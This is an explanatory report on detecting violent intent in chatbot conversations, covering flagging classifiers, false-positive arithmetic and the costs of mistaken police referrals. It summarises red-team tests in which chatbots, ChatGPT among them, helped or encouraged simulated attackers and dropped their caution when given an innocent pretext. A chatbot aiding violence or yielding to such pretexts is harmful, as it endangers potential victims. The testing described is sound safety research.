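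The officers would then have needed to take effective action, and Canadian law gave them options. According to Global News, police can seize guns without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone's possession of them endangers that person or others. A judge then reviews the seizure and can ban the person from having guns for up to five years. Anyone, including a relative, can also ask a court for an emergency ban of up to 30 days, and a court can order someone who lives with the person to store their guns elsewhere. That last measure might have mattered most here, because the attacker's own firearms licence had expired in 2024, but her mother had a valid one and police found a number of other guns in the home after the attack.

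It is uncertain whether the chats would have justified a seizure. They were scenarios, and she could have said they were fiction, but combined with her history they might well have been enough.

The measures would also have had to last until February. A 30-day ban imposed in June would have expired long before then, though a five-year ban would not. The guns previously taken from the home had gone back to their owner, so even a successful seizure could have been temporary. Nobody has said publicly when she obtained the main gun she used at the school. A search in June 2025 might have found it if it was already in the house, but if she got it later, only continued contact with her, or with whoever supplied it, could have helped.

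Suppose a report to police would have prevented the attack only if four things went right: it reached officers who knew her, they took it seriously, they found grounds to act, and their measures still held in February. If each had an even chance once the one before it had happened, a report would have prevented the attack about 6% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, the figure would be about 41%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but one would need to be very confident in every step to conclude that a report would probably have saved the victims. Even a 6% chance of saving eight people would have justified a police visit, but in June OpenAI did not know which of its flagged users would go on to kill.

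The best reason for pessimism is that she carried out the attack even though officers had already apprehended her, doctors had assessed her and police had removed guns. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that in many cases police received a report and did not react appropriately. A clumsy visit could even have made things worse, a risk Fein, Vossekuil and Holden warned about in interviews with desperate people.

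But those earlier interventions seem to have treated her as a danger mainly to herself. A threat assessment team would also have considered the danger to others. Even without proof that she was planning an attack, it could have kept checking on her after the first crisis passed and asked her mother to lock up the guns. The main argument for a report is that it could have led to this kind of slow work, but it is unclear whether a remote town with limited mental health services could have provided it.

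The second account may have been the better opportunity to intervene. If OpenAI had linked it to the first, reviewers would have seen a user return to the same subject after a ban, ask how to avoid detection and, if the November article is right, begin making things. That would have been much stronger evidence than the June scenarios that the user was moving towards an attack. A report then would also have reached the police closer to February, so any measures they took would have had less time to lapse.

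## How automated systems flag a conversation

An automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, which brought it to the attention of OpenAI's staff. Flagging means marking a conversation or account for further review. Users send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones, so employees can read only a tiny share, and software has to select which ones they see.

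OpenAI lists the tools it uses to flag conversations in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Two of them, blocklists and hash-matching, only find things that somebody has already catalogued. A blocklist contains forbidden terms or web addresses, and hash-matching compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of known illegal files. Neither is much help with a sentence that nobody has written before, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and reasoning models.

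### Classifiers and written policies

A classifier is a program that sorts content into categories, usually by scoring it for each one. A message might score 0.9 out of 1 for threats and 0.1 for self-harm. OpenAI wrote in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how developers traditionally build a classifier. They collect thousands of examples, label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train the classifier on them. The training data doesn't include the policy, so the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. It may also do badly on anything unlike its examples. If most of the threats in its training data were blunt, it could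 give a low score to someone who only hints.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a developer's policy directly to content and returns a decision with its reasoning. To change the rule, the developer rewrites the policy. The tool is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it rewarded during training for reaching the same judgements as human experts.

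Much then depends on the wording of the policy. A policy to flag any discussion of school shootings will catch worried parents, journalists and history students. A policy to flag only a stated plan to attack a named target on a given date will clear all of them, but also most of the published messages from known attackers. OpenAI observes in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams struggle to write precise rules, which can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. The ready-made policies it released with that post cover six subjects, including graphic violence and violent roleplay, but none is specifically about threats or planned attacks.

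A reviewer can read the model's reasoning to see why it flagged a conversation. But OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that this reasoning can include invented content and language that does not reflect the policy. Reviewers can use the reasoning to find where to look in the conversation, but it can't replace reading the conversation itself.

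Running a reasoning model on every message would be slow and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. For biology and self-harm, the company first runs small, fast classifiers designed to miss as little as possible, then has its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, review only the content they select. OpenAI has not said whether it handles violence the same way.

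Suppose a fast classifier sends a reasoning model 95% of the conversations that deserve a flag and 1% of the others, and the reasoning model flags 90% of the deserving conversations it receives and 5% of the rest. Together they flag 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the conversations that deserve it, and 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, of those that don't. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it cannot recover conversations the first stage missed. This is a serious weakness when looking for violent intent, because the conversations a small classifier is most likely to miss are the ones that need careful reading.

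### When no single message is alarming

OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or across several conversations. The table shows an invented example. A man who has lost his job at a garden centre makes these six requests to a chatbot over seven weeks, among hundreds of questions about cooking and football.

| Week | What he asks for | Possible innocent reason | What it adds to the sequence |
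|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help appealing against his dismissal, which he blames on his manager | Most people who lose a job are upset | A grievance against one person |
| 3 | A ninth draft of a letter to her; he mentions that his friends have stopped calling | He wants to get the letter right | Preoccupation and isolation |
| 4 | What colleagues later said about a man who attacked his old workplace | He has seen a documentary | Interest in an earlier attacker |
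| 6 | A casual message asking a former colleague whether the staff still have breakfast together on Mondays | He misses them | A time when the manager will be there |
| 7 | Advice on finding a new home for his dog | He is moving to a smaller flat | Preparation for being gone |
| 7 | A letter for his sister to open on Tuesday | He is shy about thanking her in person | A date, and perhaps a goodbye |

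A classifier that scored each message separately would probably pass all six. Read in order, they suggest fixation and possibly identification, pathway and last resort behaviour. They are not leakage, because he never says he is going to hurt anybody. He may be suicidal with no wish to harm anyone else, or he may be moving abroad and hoping to surprise his old colleagues at breakfast. Someone should look at the conversation, but they should not conclude from it that he is planning an attack.

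A rough calculation supports this caution. Suppose each request is three times as common among people planning an attack as among other users. If the six requests were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. If one user in a million is planning an attack, the odds that this man is one of them would still be about 1 to 1,400. Losing a job could explain several of the requests, so they aren't independent, and the true odds would be lower.

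The simplest way for software to combine messages is to keep the highest score that any of them received, which would miss this man entirely. Adding up the scores might catch him, but it would also catch harmless people who write a lot. A running total that fades with time can pick up a sudden burst of activity but tends to miss a grievance that builds over months. A provider can also give a reasoning model the whole history and ask whether it fits the policy. This is closest to what a threat assessor does, but it is expensive, and if the provider saves money by supplying a summary instead, the summary may leave out the dog. OpenAI's April post doesn't explain how its system combines messages.

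OpenAI uses information from more than one chat. On 30 October 2026 it announced that when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement does not define a warning sign. The meaning of "recent" also matters. If it means the last few days, the system would consider what the user wrote about the dog and the letter to the sister, but not what they wrote about the manager.

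### Where to set the threshold

The software sends a conversation to a human reviewer when its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, and because the base rate is so low, even a small drop in specificity can add many false alarms for each additional true case.

Only a better detector can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. For example, OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for images of child sexual abuse would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right.

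A provider can also set several thresholds with different consequences. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. As with threats in schools, weak evidence can justify a mild response, because irritating a novelist with an unnecessarily cautious answer does far less harm than an unnecessary police visit can do to a family.

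### Hard negatives and hard positives

Engineers use the term "hard negative" for a harmless example that resembles a dangerous one. OpenAI mentions several kinds, including fiction, history, politics, questions about the news, and expressions of fear or anger. A crime novelist may write more violent and detailed passages than a real attacker would. Many people ask about the killer in the days after a massacre, so interest in attackers is much weaker evidence of violent intent then than usual. Someone who types that he could murder his boss is usually just angry.

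Intrusive thoughts are harder for software to recognise. These are unwanted images or impulses that horrify the person who has them, and they are common in obsessive-compulsive disorder. A new father might write that he keeps picturing himself stabbing his baby. The message mentions a victim and a violent act, but he is asking for help because he dreads the idea. A clumsy response could convince him that he is dangerous and stop him from telling a doctor.

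People who fear being attacked also use the language of threats. If a woman writes that her former husband has promised to kill her on Friday, her message contains a target, a threat and a date. She may need help urgently, but a system that doesn't reliably identify who is threatening whom could flag her as the suspect.

Hard positives are dangerous conversations that look harmless. Some look harmless because the user hides their intent. In March 2026 Follman, reporting for Mother Jones, asked ChatGPT a practical question about firearms without giving a violent purpose, and it answered in detail. A sports shooter could have asked the same question, and no classifier can detect an intention that leaves no trace in the text. Other conversations look harmless because they are short. The Florida State student's long chat history gave OpenAI plenty to analyse, but a person who opens an account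 and asks two short questions leaves almost nothing for a system that looks for patterns.

A case involving Anthropic's chatbot Claude was much easier to flag. A Florida woman allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun, Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) reports. An arrest report says that Claude's safety systems flagged the alleged threats and that human review followed, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed the case, but if the arrest report is accurate, the company, like OpenAI, has people check automated flags. A system that can flag such an explicit threat might still miss the man from the garden centre.

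### Measured accuracy

OpenAI has published accuracy figures for gpt-oss-safeguard on content moderation in general, but not for violent intent separately. In the company's internal test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and was counted as correct only if it got every policy right. OpenAI reports that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard did this for 46.3% of texts and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. A model's accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. For example, with five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

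On two public sets of test messages, the larger version had F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with positive predictive value, of 82.9% and 79.3%. But harmful messages are usually far more common in a test set than in everyday use, so a much larger share of its flags on ordinary users would be wrong.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company can collect that many insults or obscene messages, but not that many conversations with people who went on to carry out an attack, because only a few such attacks are known.

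Academic work offers limited help. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) applies three open models, Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2, to texts about harming oneself or others. Its literature review found only a few studies of life-threatening language and describes others on threats in Urdu. Treating self-harm and harm to others as one category is reasonable for finding people in danger, but a provider also has to distinguish them because they require different responses.

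The most relevant error rate comes from Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs from harmed users. The researchers confirmed 82 of the 133 messages that their language model had marked as violent, a positive predictive value of 62%. The 51 mistakes amount to only about one per 7,700 messages in the logs, but they make up more than a third of the marked messages because real violent thoughts were also rare. Since these users had already come to harm, violent messages were probably more common in their chats than in most people's.

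These figures measure only how often software agrees with a human reader about what a text contains. That is enough for content a reviewer can verify by looking at it. When the AI company fal tested OpenAI's image classifier, for example, its reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown images of child abuse, according to Newsroom America. But no reviewer can determine whether the man from the garden centre was going to attack by reading his chats, however carefully. A model trained to match expert judgements will reproduce the experts' mistakes, and the experts usually never find out what happened.

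A better test would mix the logs of real attackers with those of ordinary users and measure how many of each a detector flags. None of the tests described here did this. The Florida logs are available and a judge has ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge logs, so outside researchers could begin such a test. But with very few attackers, the result would be imprecise. If a detector caught five out of five, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 50%. Anyone writing a policy for the test would also know from news reports what those attackers had typed, which would make detection look easier than it is.

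A provider can more easily estimate the share of harmless users that its system flags, because reviewers can check a random sample. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data from the second half of 2026. The share of flags that reviewers dismissed would be a useful figure to include.

### Outside tests of whether chatbots notice

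Outsiders cannot see which conversations a provider flags, so they test the chatbot's replies, but these do not always show whether a conversation was flagged. A chatbot may answer a worrying question while a separate system flags the conversation, or it may refuse to answer without anyone at the company hearing about it.

Follman ran a longer test on 14 April 2026, pretending for about 20 minutes to be preparing a mass shooting. He never said outright that he was going to kill people, but he mentioned earlier school massacres and said he did not have much time left. On his first account, ChatGPT became cautious when he hinted at a violent purpose and stayed that way. On a second account, which he set up in about a minute, it answered many of his questions and encouraged him. It later became cautious, relented when he gave an innocent reason for asking, and finally held firm.

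A threat assessment expert who read the whole exchange told Mother Jones that the safeguards were sporadic at best. The signs were all in one short conversation, so ChatGPT did not need to remember anything from weeks earlier to notice them. Two accounts are too few to estimate how often the safeguards fail, but they do show that very similar behaviour can get very different responses. Follman asked OpenAI whether its review system had flagged him, and the company declined to answer. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

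The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a larger test with CNN in late 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Character.AI and Claude, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. xAI's Grok was not among them. The scenarios were based on kinds of attack that have occurred in the United States and Europe, such as school shootings and knife attacks, and the fictional boys signalled an interest in violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

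On average, the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12% of cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Most failed to connect the warning signs with the direction of the conversation and gave out potentially sensitive information within the same short exchange. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused to help most of the time, but only Claude reliably discouraged the user. Discouragement is better evidence of recognition than refusal, because a chatbot can refuse a question based on its subject alone but has to respond to the user's apparent intent when it talks them out of an attack. Claude's result suggests that the failures were avoidable even with 2025 technology.

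Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. All the test personas were interested in violence, so the test did not measure how often each chatbot would lecture or refuse users with legitimate questions, such as novelists or history students. A chatbot that refused everyone would have scored very well. The providers have since released new models, and OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's recognition of subtle warning signs in long conversations.

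OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can get worse over long conversations, Gizmodo reported. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* presents a benchmark, or standard test, made up of exchanges with many messages. Earlier benchmarks such as XGUARD and ExtremeAIGC examine whether someone can make a model produce extremist material. The new one examines how a chatbot deals with a person who is gradually coming to accept violence, which is closer to the problem of leakage.

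Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, found a similar weakness in tests of chatbots on mental health. The chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", clear signs of a crisis scattered through a conversation, and got distracted by side issues. The nonprofit argued that good results on explicit questions about suicide do not show how chatbots handle most mental health problems. The same is probably true of violence, where a model that passes a test made of open threats may fail with people who never make one.

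### Conversations that nobody checks

Automated detectors often don't run on business accounts, so even a very good one would miss threats there. This matters because most of the half-dozen chatbot cases that one threat assessment leader described to Mother Jones involved possible workplace violence at companies. Investigators found the chats only because they were already looking into the people involved for other reasons. Employers could check their own accounts, but the threat assessment leader said most don't know to look.

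Many apps run on another company's model. A developer who adds gpt-oss-safeguard to an app chooses the policy it applies and decides what, if anything, to do with the results. Laws and policies aimed at providers would not cover an open-weight chatbot that someone runs on their own computer. No one knows how many people planning violence use such models, and more could turn to them if monitoring becomes stricter elsewhere.

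Automated systems may also recognise threats less reliably in some languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used exam questions and did not measure how well the model classifies content. The larger version, at its highest reasoning setting, scored about 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba. If its ability to recognise threats varies similarly, it would miss more threats and mistakenly flag more harmless messages in Yoruba than in Spanish.

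## How many false alarms to expect and what they cost

A provider that scans a billion people for a hundred future attackers will flag mostly harmless users, even if its software is extremely accurate. How much this matters depends on what happens to those users. A false alarm does little harm if it takes up two minutes of a reviewer's time, but it can do a lot if it brings armed police to a family's door.

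### The formula and a worked example

The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are real attackers, depends on three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all users who are attackers and get flagged by the test. The denominator is that share plus the share of all users who are harmless but get flagged.

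OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. All the other figures in this example are invented. Suppose 100 of those users are going to carry out an attack in the next year and have told the chatbot something revealing, so the base rate is one in 12 million. The provider checks each user once. A fast classifier catches 90% of the attackers and clears 99.9% of the harmless users. A reasoning model then checks the users the classifier flagged, catching 90% of the attackers among them and clearing 99% of the harmless users. A human reviewer checks those who are still flagged, catching 90% of the attackers and clearing 95% of the harmless users.

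| Last check | Attackers still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 90 | 1,200,000 | 0.0075% (1 in 13,000) |
| Reasoning model | 81 | 12,000 | 0.7% (1 in 150) |
| Human reviewer | 73 | 600 | 11% (1 in 9) |

The classifier is right about 99.9% of harmless users, yet more than 99.99% of the people it flags are harmless.

Even so, 99.9% is optimistic compared with the closest published measurement. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that checks for signs of suicide and self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that led the study. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, which is a specificity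 of 99.2%. At that specificity, checking 1.2 billion users once would wrongly flag about 10 million people.

The model's PPV was still 55% because about 1% of the conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The clinicians also judged only what each conversation contained, not what the person did afterward.

### How the assumptions change the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows who is left after the human review.

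| Assumption | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 73 | 600 | 11% |
| 1,000 attackers instead of 100 | 729 | 600 | 55% |
| 10 attackers | 7 | 600 | 1% |
| Classifier clears 99.99% of harmless users | 73 | 60 | 55% |
| Classifier clears 99% | 73 | 6,000 | 1% |
| Reviewer clears 90% | 73 | 1,200 | 6% |
| Every check catches 100% of attackers | 100 | 600 | 14% |
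| Every check catches 70% | 34 | 600 | 5% |

The number of attackers is the least certain assumption. The figure of 100 may be far too high if an attack means a mass shooting, and is probably too low if it includes every planned killing of a partner or colleague. Multiplying the number of attackers by ten improves the PPV as much as cutting false alarms to a tenth. *Who Wrote This? (2026)* applies the same formula to software that detects AI-written essays. If a detector catches 95% of these essays and wrongly flags 5% of the others, about 16% of its flags are correct when AI wrote 1% of all essays, and 95% are correct when AI wrote half.

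Catching more of the attackers matters for the victims, but it hardly changes the PPV. Even with perfect sensitivity, six harmless people are flagged for every attacker.

The example also assumes that the provider checks each user only once. If the provider checked everyone each week and the classifier's mistakes were independent from week to week, the classifier would raise about 62 million false flags a year. In practice, it would often flag the same novelists again, and reviewers could remember having cleared them. But reviewers couldn't ignore these users forever, because someone who was harmless in March may be planning an attack in June.

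Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses the formula to criticise tools that predict whether American defendants will commit violence before trial. If 3% of defendants will be rearrested for a violent felony, a "high risk" label must be 32 times as common among that 3% as among other defendants to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that for current tools it is only 2 to 6 times as common. Adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies does not help, because it leaves people ranked in the same order.

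For the chatbot provider, the necessary ratio is about 12 million, and the three checks together are supposed to achieve about 1.5 million. Such a high ratio may be possible because most users never write about violence, and software can easily clear them. It is harder to tell attackers from harmless people among the users who do. The human reviewer in the example is 18 times as likely to refer an attacker as a harmless person. Among the threateners studied by Almond and colleagues, no warning behaviour was more than about four times as common in those who became violent as in those who didn't. If the reviewer caught 90% of attackers but had a ratio of only 4, he would refer 2,700 harmless users, and fewer than 3% of the people he referred would be attackers.

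### Why checks that read the same text are not independent

The example multiplies the error rates, which is correct only if the checks make mistakes independently. But the classifier, the reasoning model and the reviewer all read the same conversation, so a story about shooting up a real school may mislead all three for the same reason.

Suppose 5,000 of the 1.2 million harmless users whom the classifier flagged have written something so convincing that the reasoning model and the reviewer each escalate 90% of those they see. About 4,050 of these users are then reported to the police, along with roughly 600 other harmless users, and the PPV falls from 11% to 1.5%. Tests of the reasoning model might not reveal the problem, because it would still clear 98.6% of the harmless users it saw. The reviewer's specificity would fall to about 72%, because many of the harmless users he saw would be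 these hard cases.

Stamatis and colleagues' results show how much mistakes can overlap. They ran their language model four times on each conversation and, in the test above, counted a flag only if at least three runs agreed. If each run had wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, this rule would have wrongly flagged about one harmless conversation in 2,000. The actual rate was 5 in 594, or about one in 120. Even 5% is a high estimate, because in an earlier sample all the runs together had flagged fewer than 6% of conversations.

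Human reviewers can repeat a program's mistake. In February 2021, Google's software wrongly flagged photographs that two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, had taken of their small sons' infected genitals at the request of medical professionals. Google employees who reviewed the images made the same mistake, according to the digital rights group EFF, and the company reported both men. The employees had the same pictures as the software and did not know why the fathers had taken them.

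This weakens human review, a common safeguard. The European Union's highest court relies partly on human reviewers to control false positives in the automated screening of air passengers, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance (2025)*. Human review can remove many careless errors, and a reviewer who gets new information, for example by speaking to a relative, can also correct errors that come from the text itself. The police can get such information, which a provider usually can't, but someone has to involve them before knowing whether it was necessary.

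Overlap is less of a problem for catching attackers. If the conversations that the classifier recognises as dangerous are also easy for the reviewer to recognise, the reviewer will miss fewer of the remaining attackers than the example assumes. The final count of attackers caught would then be between 73 and 90.

### The break-even rule

A referral is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let p be the probability that the user will attack, B the net benefit of referring a real attacker, and C the cost of referring someone harmless. The expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Setting pB > (1 − p)C and rearranging gives the rule: refer when

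p > C / (B + C)

If referring an attacker does 99 times as much good as referring a harmless person does harm, the threshold for referral is a 1% chance that the person is an attacker. Psychiatrists similarly accept many unnecessary hospitalisations because releasing a dangerous patient can end in death, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

B is much smaller than the harm an attack does, since a referral may not stop the attack. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a report could have prevented the killings only if four steps all succeeded. Each had an even chance, so the report had only a 6% chance of working. If an attack would kill eight people who would each have lived another 40 years, a referral with a 6% chance of preventing it saves about 20 years of life on average.

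After the human review, about eight harmless people remain for each attacker, so referring everyone who remains does more good than harm if the average false referral does less harm than the loss of about 2.4 years of life. If the provider skipped the human review, there would be 148 harmless people per attacker and the limit would fall to seven weeks. If it sent the police everyone the classifier flagged, the limit would be about 13 hours. If attacks killed one person on average instead of eight, each limit would be an eighth as large.

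These limits leave out injuries, grief and fear, and years of life are a crude way to measure a wrongful arrest. But they show that sending police to everyone a classifier flags would almost certainly do more harm than good, while referring the people left after three good checks could easily be justified. The provider should also apply the rule to each person separately, because an average of 11% may combine a few users who are very likely to attack with hundreds who almost certainly won't, and only the first group may be worth referring.

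One objection is that the rule lets a large benefit to some people justify harming others who have done nothing. American law is stricter when someone's liberty is at stake. Federal courts require "clear and convincing evidence" of dangerousness before detaining a defendant, and federal judges in a survey that Pollanen cites put that standard at about 75%. Pollanen recommends that courts not use a "high risk for violence" label to support a high-confidence detention decision if its PPV is below 20%, and even the optimistic worked example has a PPV lower than that.

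Police questioning someone briefly does far less harm than locking him up, so a much lower threshold makes sense for a visit. But a provider can't control what happens after it makes a referral, so C has to include the chance that the police or a court will react badly.

### School monitoring

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to search what pupils write on school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. This closely parallels monitoring chatbots. Companies usually keep their false alert rates secret, but journalists obtained figures for Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request.

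*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. One former pupil said it had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The rest were real concerns of some kind, but a real concern can be far less serious than a planned attack. Officials have also said that the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so the software has some use.

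In another district, Gaggle flagged almost 2,200 pupils in one year, about 10% of the total, according to Value The Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. One girl there had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. If one pupil in 10,000 in such a district were planning an attack, at most about one in 1,000 flagged pupils would be planning one.

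A counsellor in the district defended the false alarms because they gave her a chance to meet pupils she didn't know. For her, C may be close to zero or negative, since a lonely pupil could benefit from the conversation. C is far higher when an alert leads to an arrest.

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in an online chat, after friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. They interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. Her parents could not speak to her until the next day, according to their lawsuit. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, had a psychologist evaluate her and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Two years later she was still terrified of meeting one of the officers, her mother said.

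Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye he wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The software had found a sentence that did mention killing people, and most of the harm came from how the adults responded.

Lurye also describes a case in which a company alerted the authorities itself. A girl in Florida joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. This account comes from the girl's lawyer, who had reason to emphasise how harmless the joke was. A fast response is essential when an attack is imminent, but it leaves little time to find out whether somebody was joking.

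False alarms also leave records that can leak. Newsday reports that a school district mistakenly gave journalists almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which anyone with the link could read without a password. A chatbot provider's file on a flagged user could contain months of private conversations, and a leak would harm the user even if the police had quickly cleared him.

### Mistaken reports of child abuse

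Technology companies have reported suspected child abuse on a much larger scale than threats of violence. Error rates depend heavily on what the software is meant to detect. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives the companies' own figures. Google matches files against known abuse images, and reviewers did not confirm 1.1% of its flags in 2023 and 0.5% in 2024. Yubo, a social network popular with teenagers, looks for new abuse images and for adults grooming children. Its moderators took no action on 20% of flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024.

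Detecting grooming is the better comparison for detecting threats, since both require someone to interpret a conversation. But a reviewer can often see grooming in the messages, whereas an attack hasn't happened yet. Some companies' figures also leave out many errors. Meta's 2024 error rate of 0.1% includes only decisions Meta reversed after users appealed, and people who don't know that a company has reported them can't appeal.

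The case of the San Francisco father, who gave his name only as Mark, shows how a mistaken report can harm someone. The police investigated him for almost ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Google had closed his account, so he lost his emails, contacts, phone plan and photographs of his son's first years. Without his old number and email address, he could not get the security codes for his other accounts, according to a New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Google refused his appeal without giving a reason, and he did not get his data back even after the police had cleared him.

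Mistaken reports also use up police time. Germany's federal police received 205,728 tips about child abuse from an American clearing house in 2024, of which 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, according to the interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025). Some of the other 48% may have described acts that are crimes in the United States, so they weren't necessarily all mistakes. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the police eventually passed cases to the state authorities about 16,000 times, and describes officers as overwhelmed by the volume.

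If an officer spent ten minutes on each irrelevant tip, the tips would take about 16,500 hours a year, or roughly ten full-time jobs. A false report of a planned attack takes much longer because somebody has to find the person and talk to them. At 20 hours each, the 600 false referrals in the worked example would take 12,000 hours, which police forces around the world could easily handle. Without the human review, there would be 12,000 false referrals, which would take 240,000 hours.

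Delay may be a worse problem than the hours of work. The European Commission reports that in 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with low-priority tips about child abuse, some dating back to 2018. A warning of an attack could become useless in a few days. If most referrals turn out to be false, officers may also stop treating new ones as urgent.

Child abuse reports that people make without software are also often wrong or impossible to confirm. Santa Clara University cites a 2018 investigation that found 3.5 million reports of suspected abuse in the United States, of which authorities verified 680,000, about 19%. Many of the unverified reports may have been true, but the figure suggests that society accepts several unconfirmed reports for each confirmed one when the possible harm is serious and the response usually starts with questions.

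### Police visits and involuntary hospitalisation

In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to the police. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that critics worried this would send armed officers to people in a mental health crisis. They also worried about swatting, in which someone fakes an emergency to bring armed police to another person's home. Anyone with access to a victim's account could attempt this by typing a threat into it.

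Such visits can end in death. Police reportedly killed Alexander Taylor in April 2025 after he had asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity, according to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI users*. The account doesn't suggest that OpenAI had called the police. The case shows the danger of an armed response to someone in his state, but not how often a referral would lead to an armed response.

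Facebook began using software in 2017 to find users at risk of suicide and alert emergency services, but it seems to have published no figures on how many of these users were in danger or what happened to them. School monitoring gives some idea of how often alerts lead to coercion. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, Lurye reports, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of these pupils may have needed it urgently. A lawyer from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that a very high proportion of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging.

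The best evidence on the effects of involuntary hospitalisation comes from adults in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Some doctors there hospitalise many more people than others, and which doctor evaluates a patient is close to random because it depends mainly on who is free. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses this to compare similar patients whose doctors were more or less likely to hospitalise. About 43% of patients were judgement calls, whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others released.

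Hospitalisation worsened outcomes for these patients on average. In the three months after the evaluation, it raised the probability of a violent crime charge by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%, and the probability of death by suicide or overdose by 1 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%. Patients also earned less, and more of them used homeless shelters for the first time. Emanuel and colleagues think that losing work and housing outweighed the benefit of treatment.

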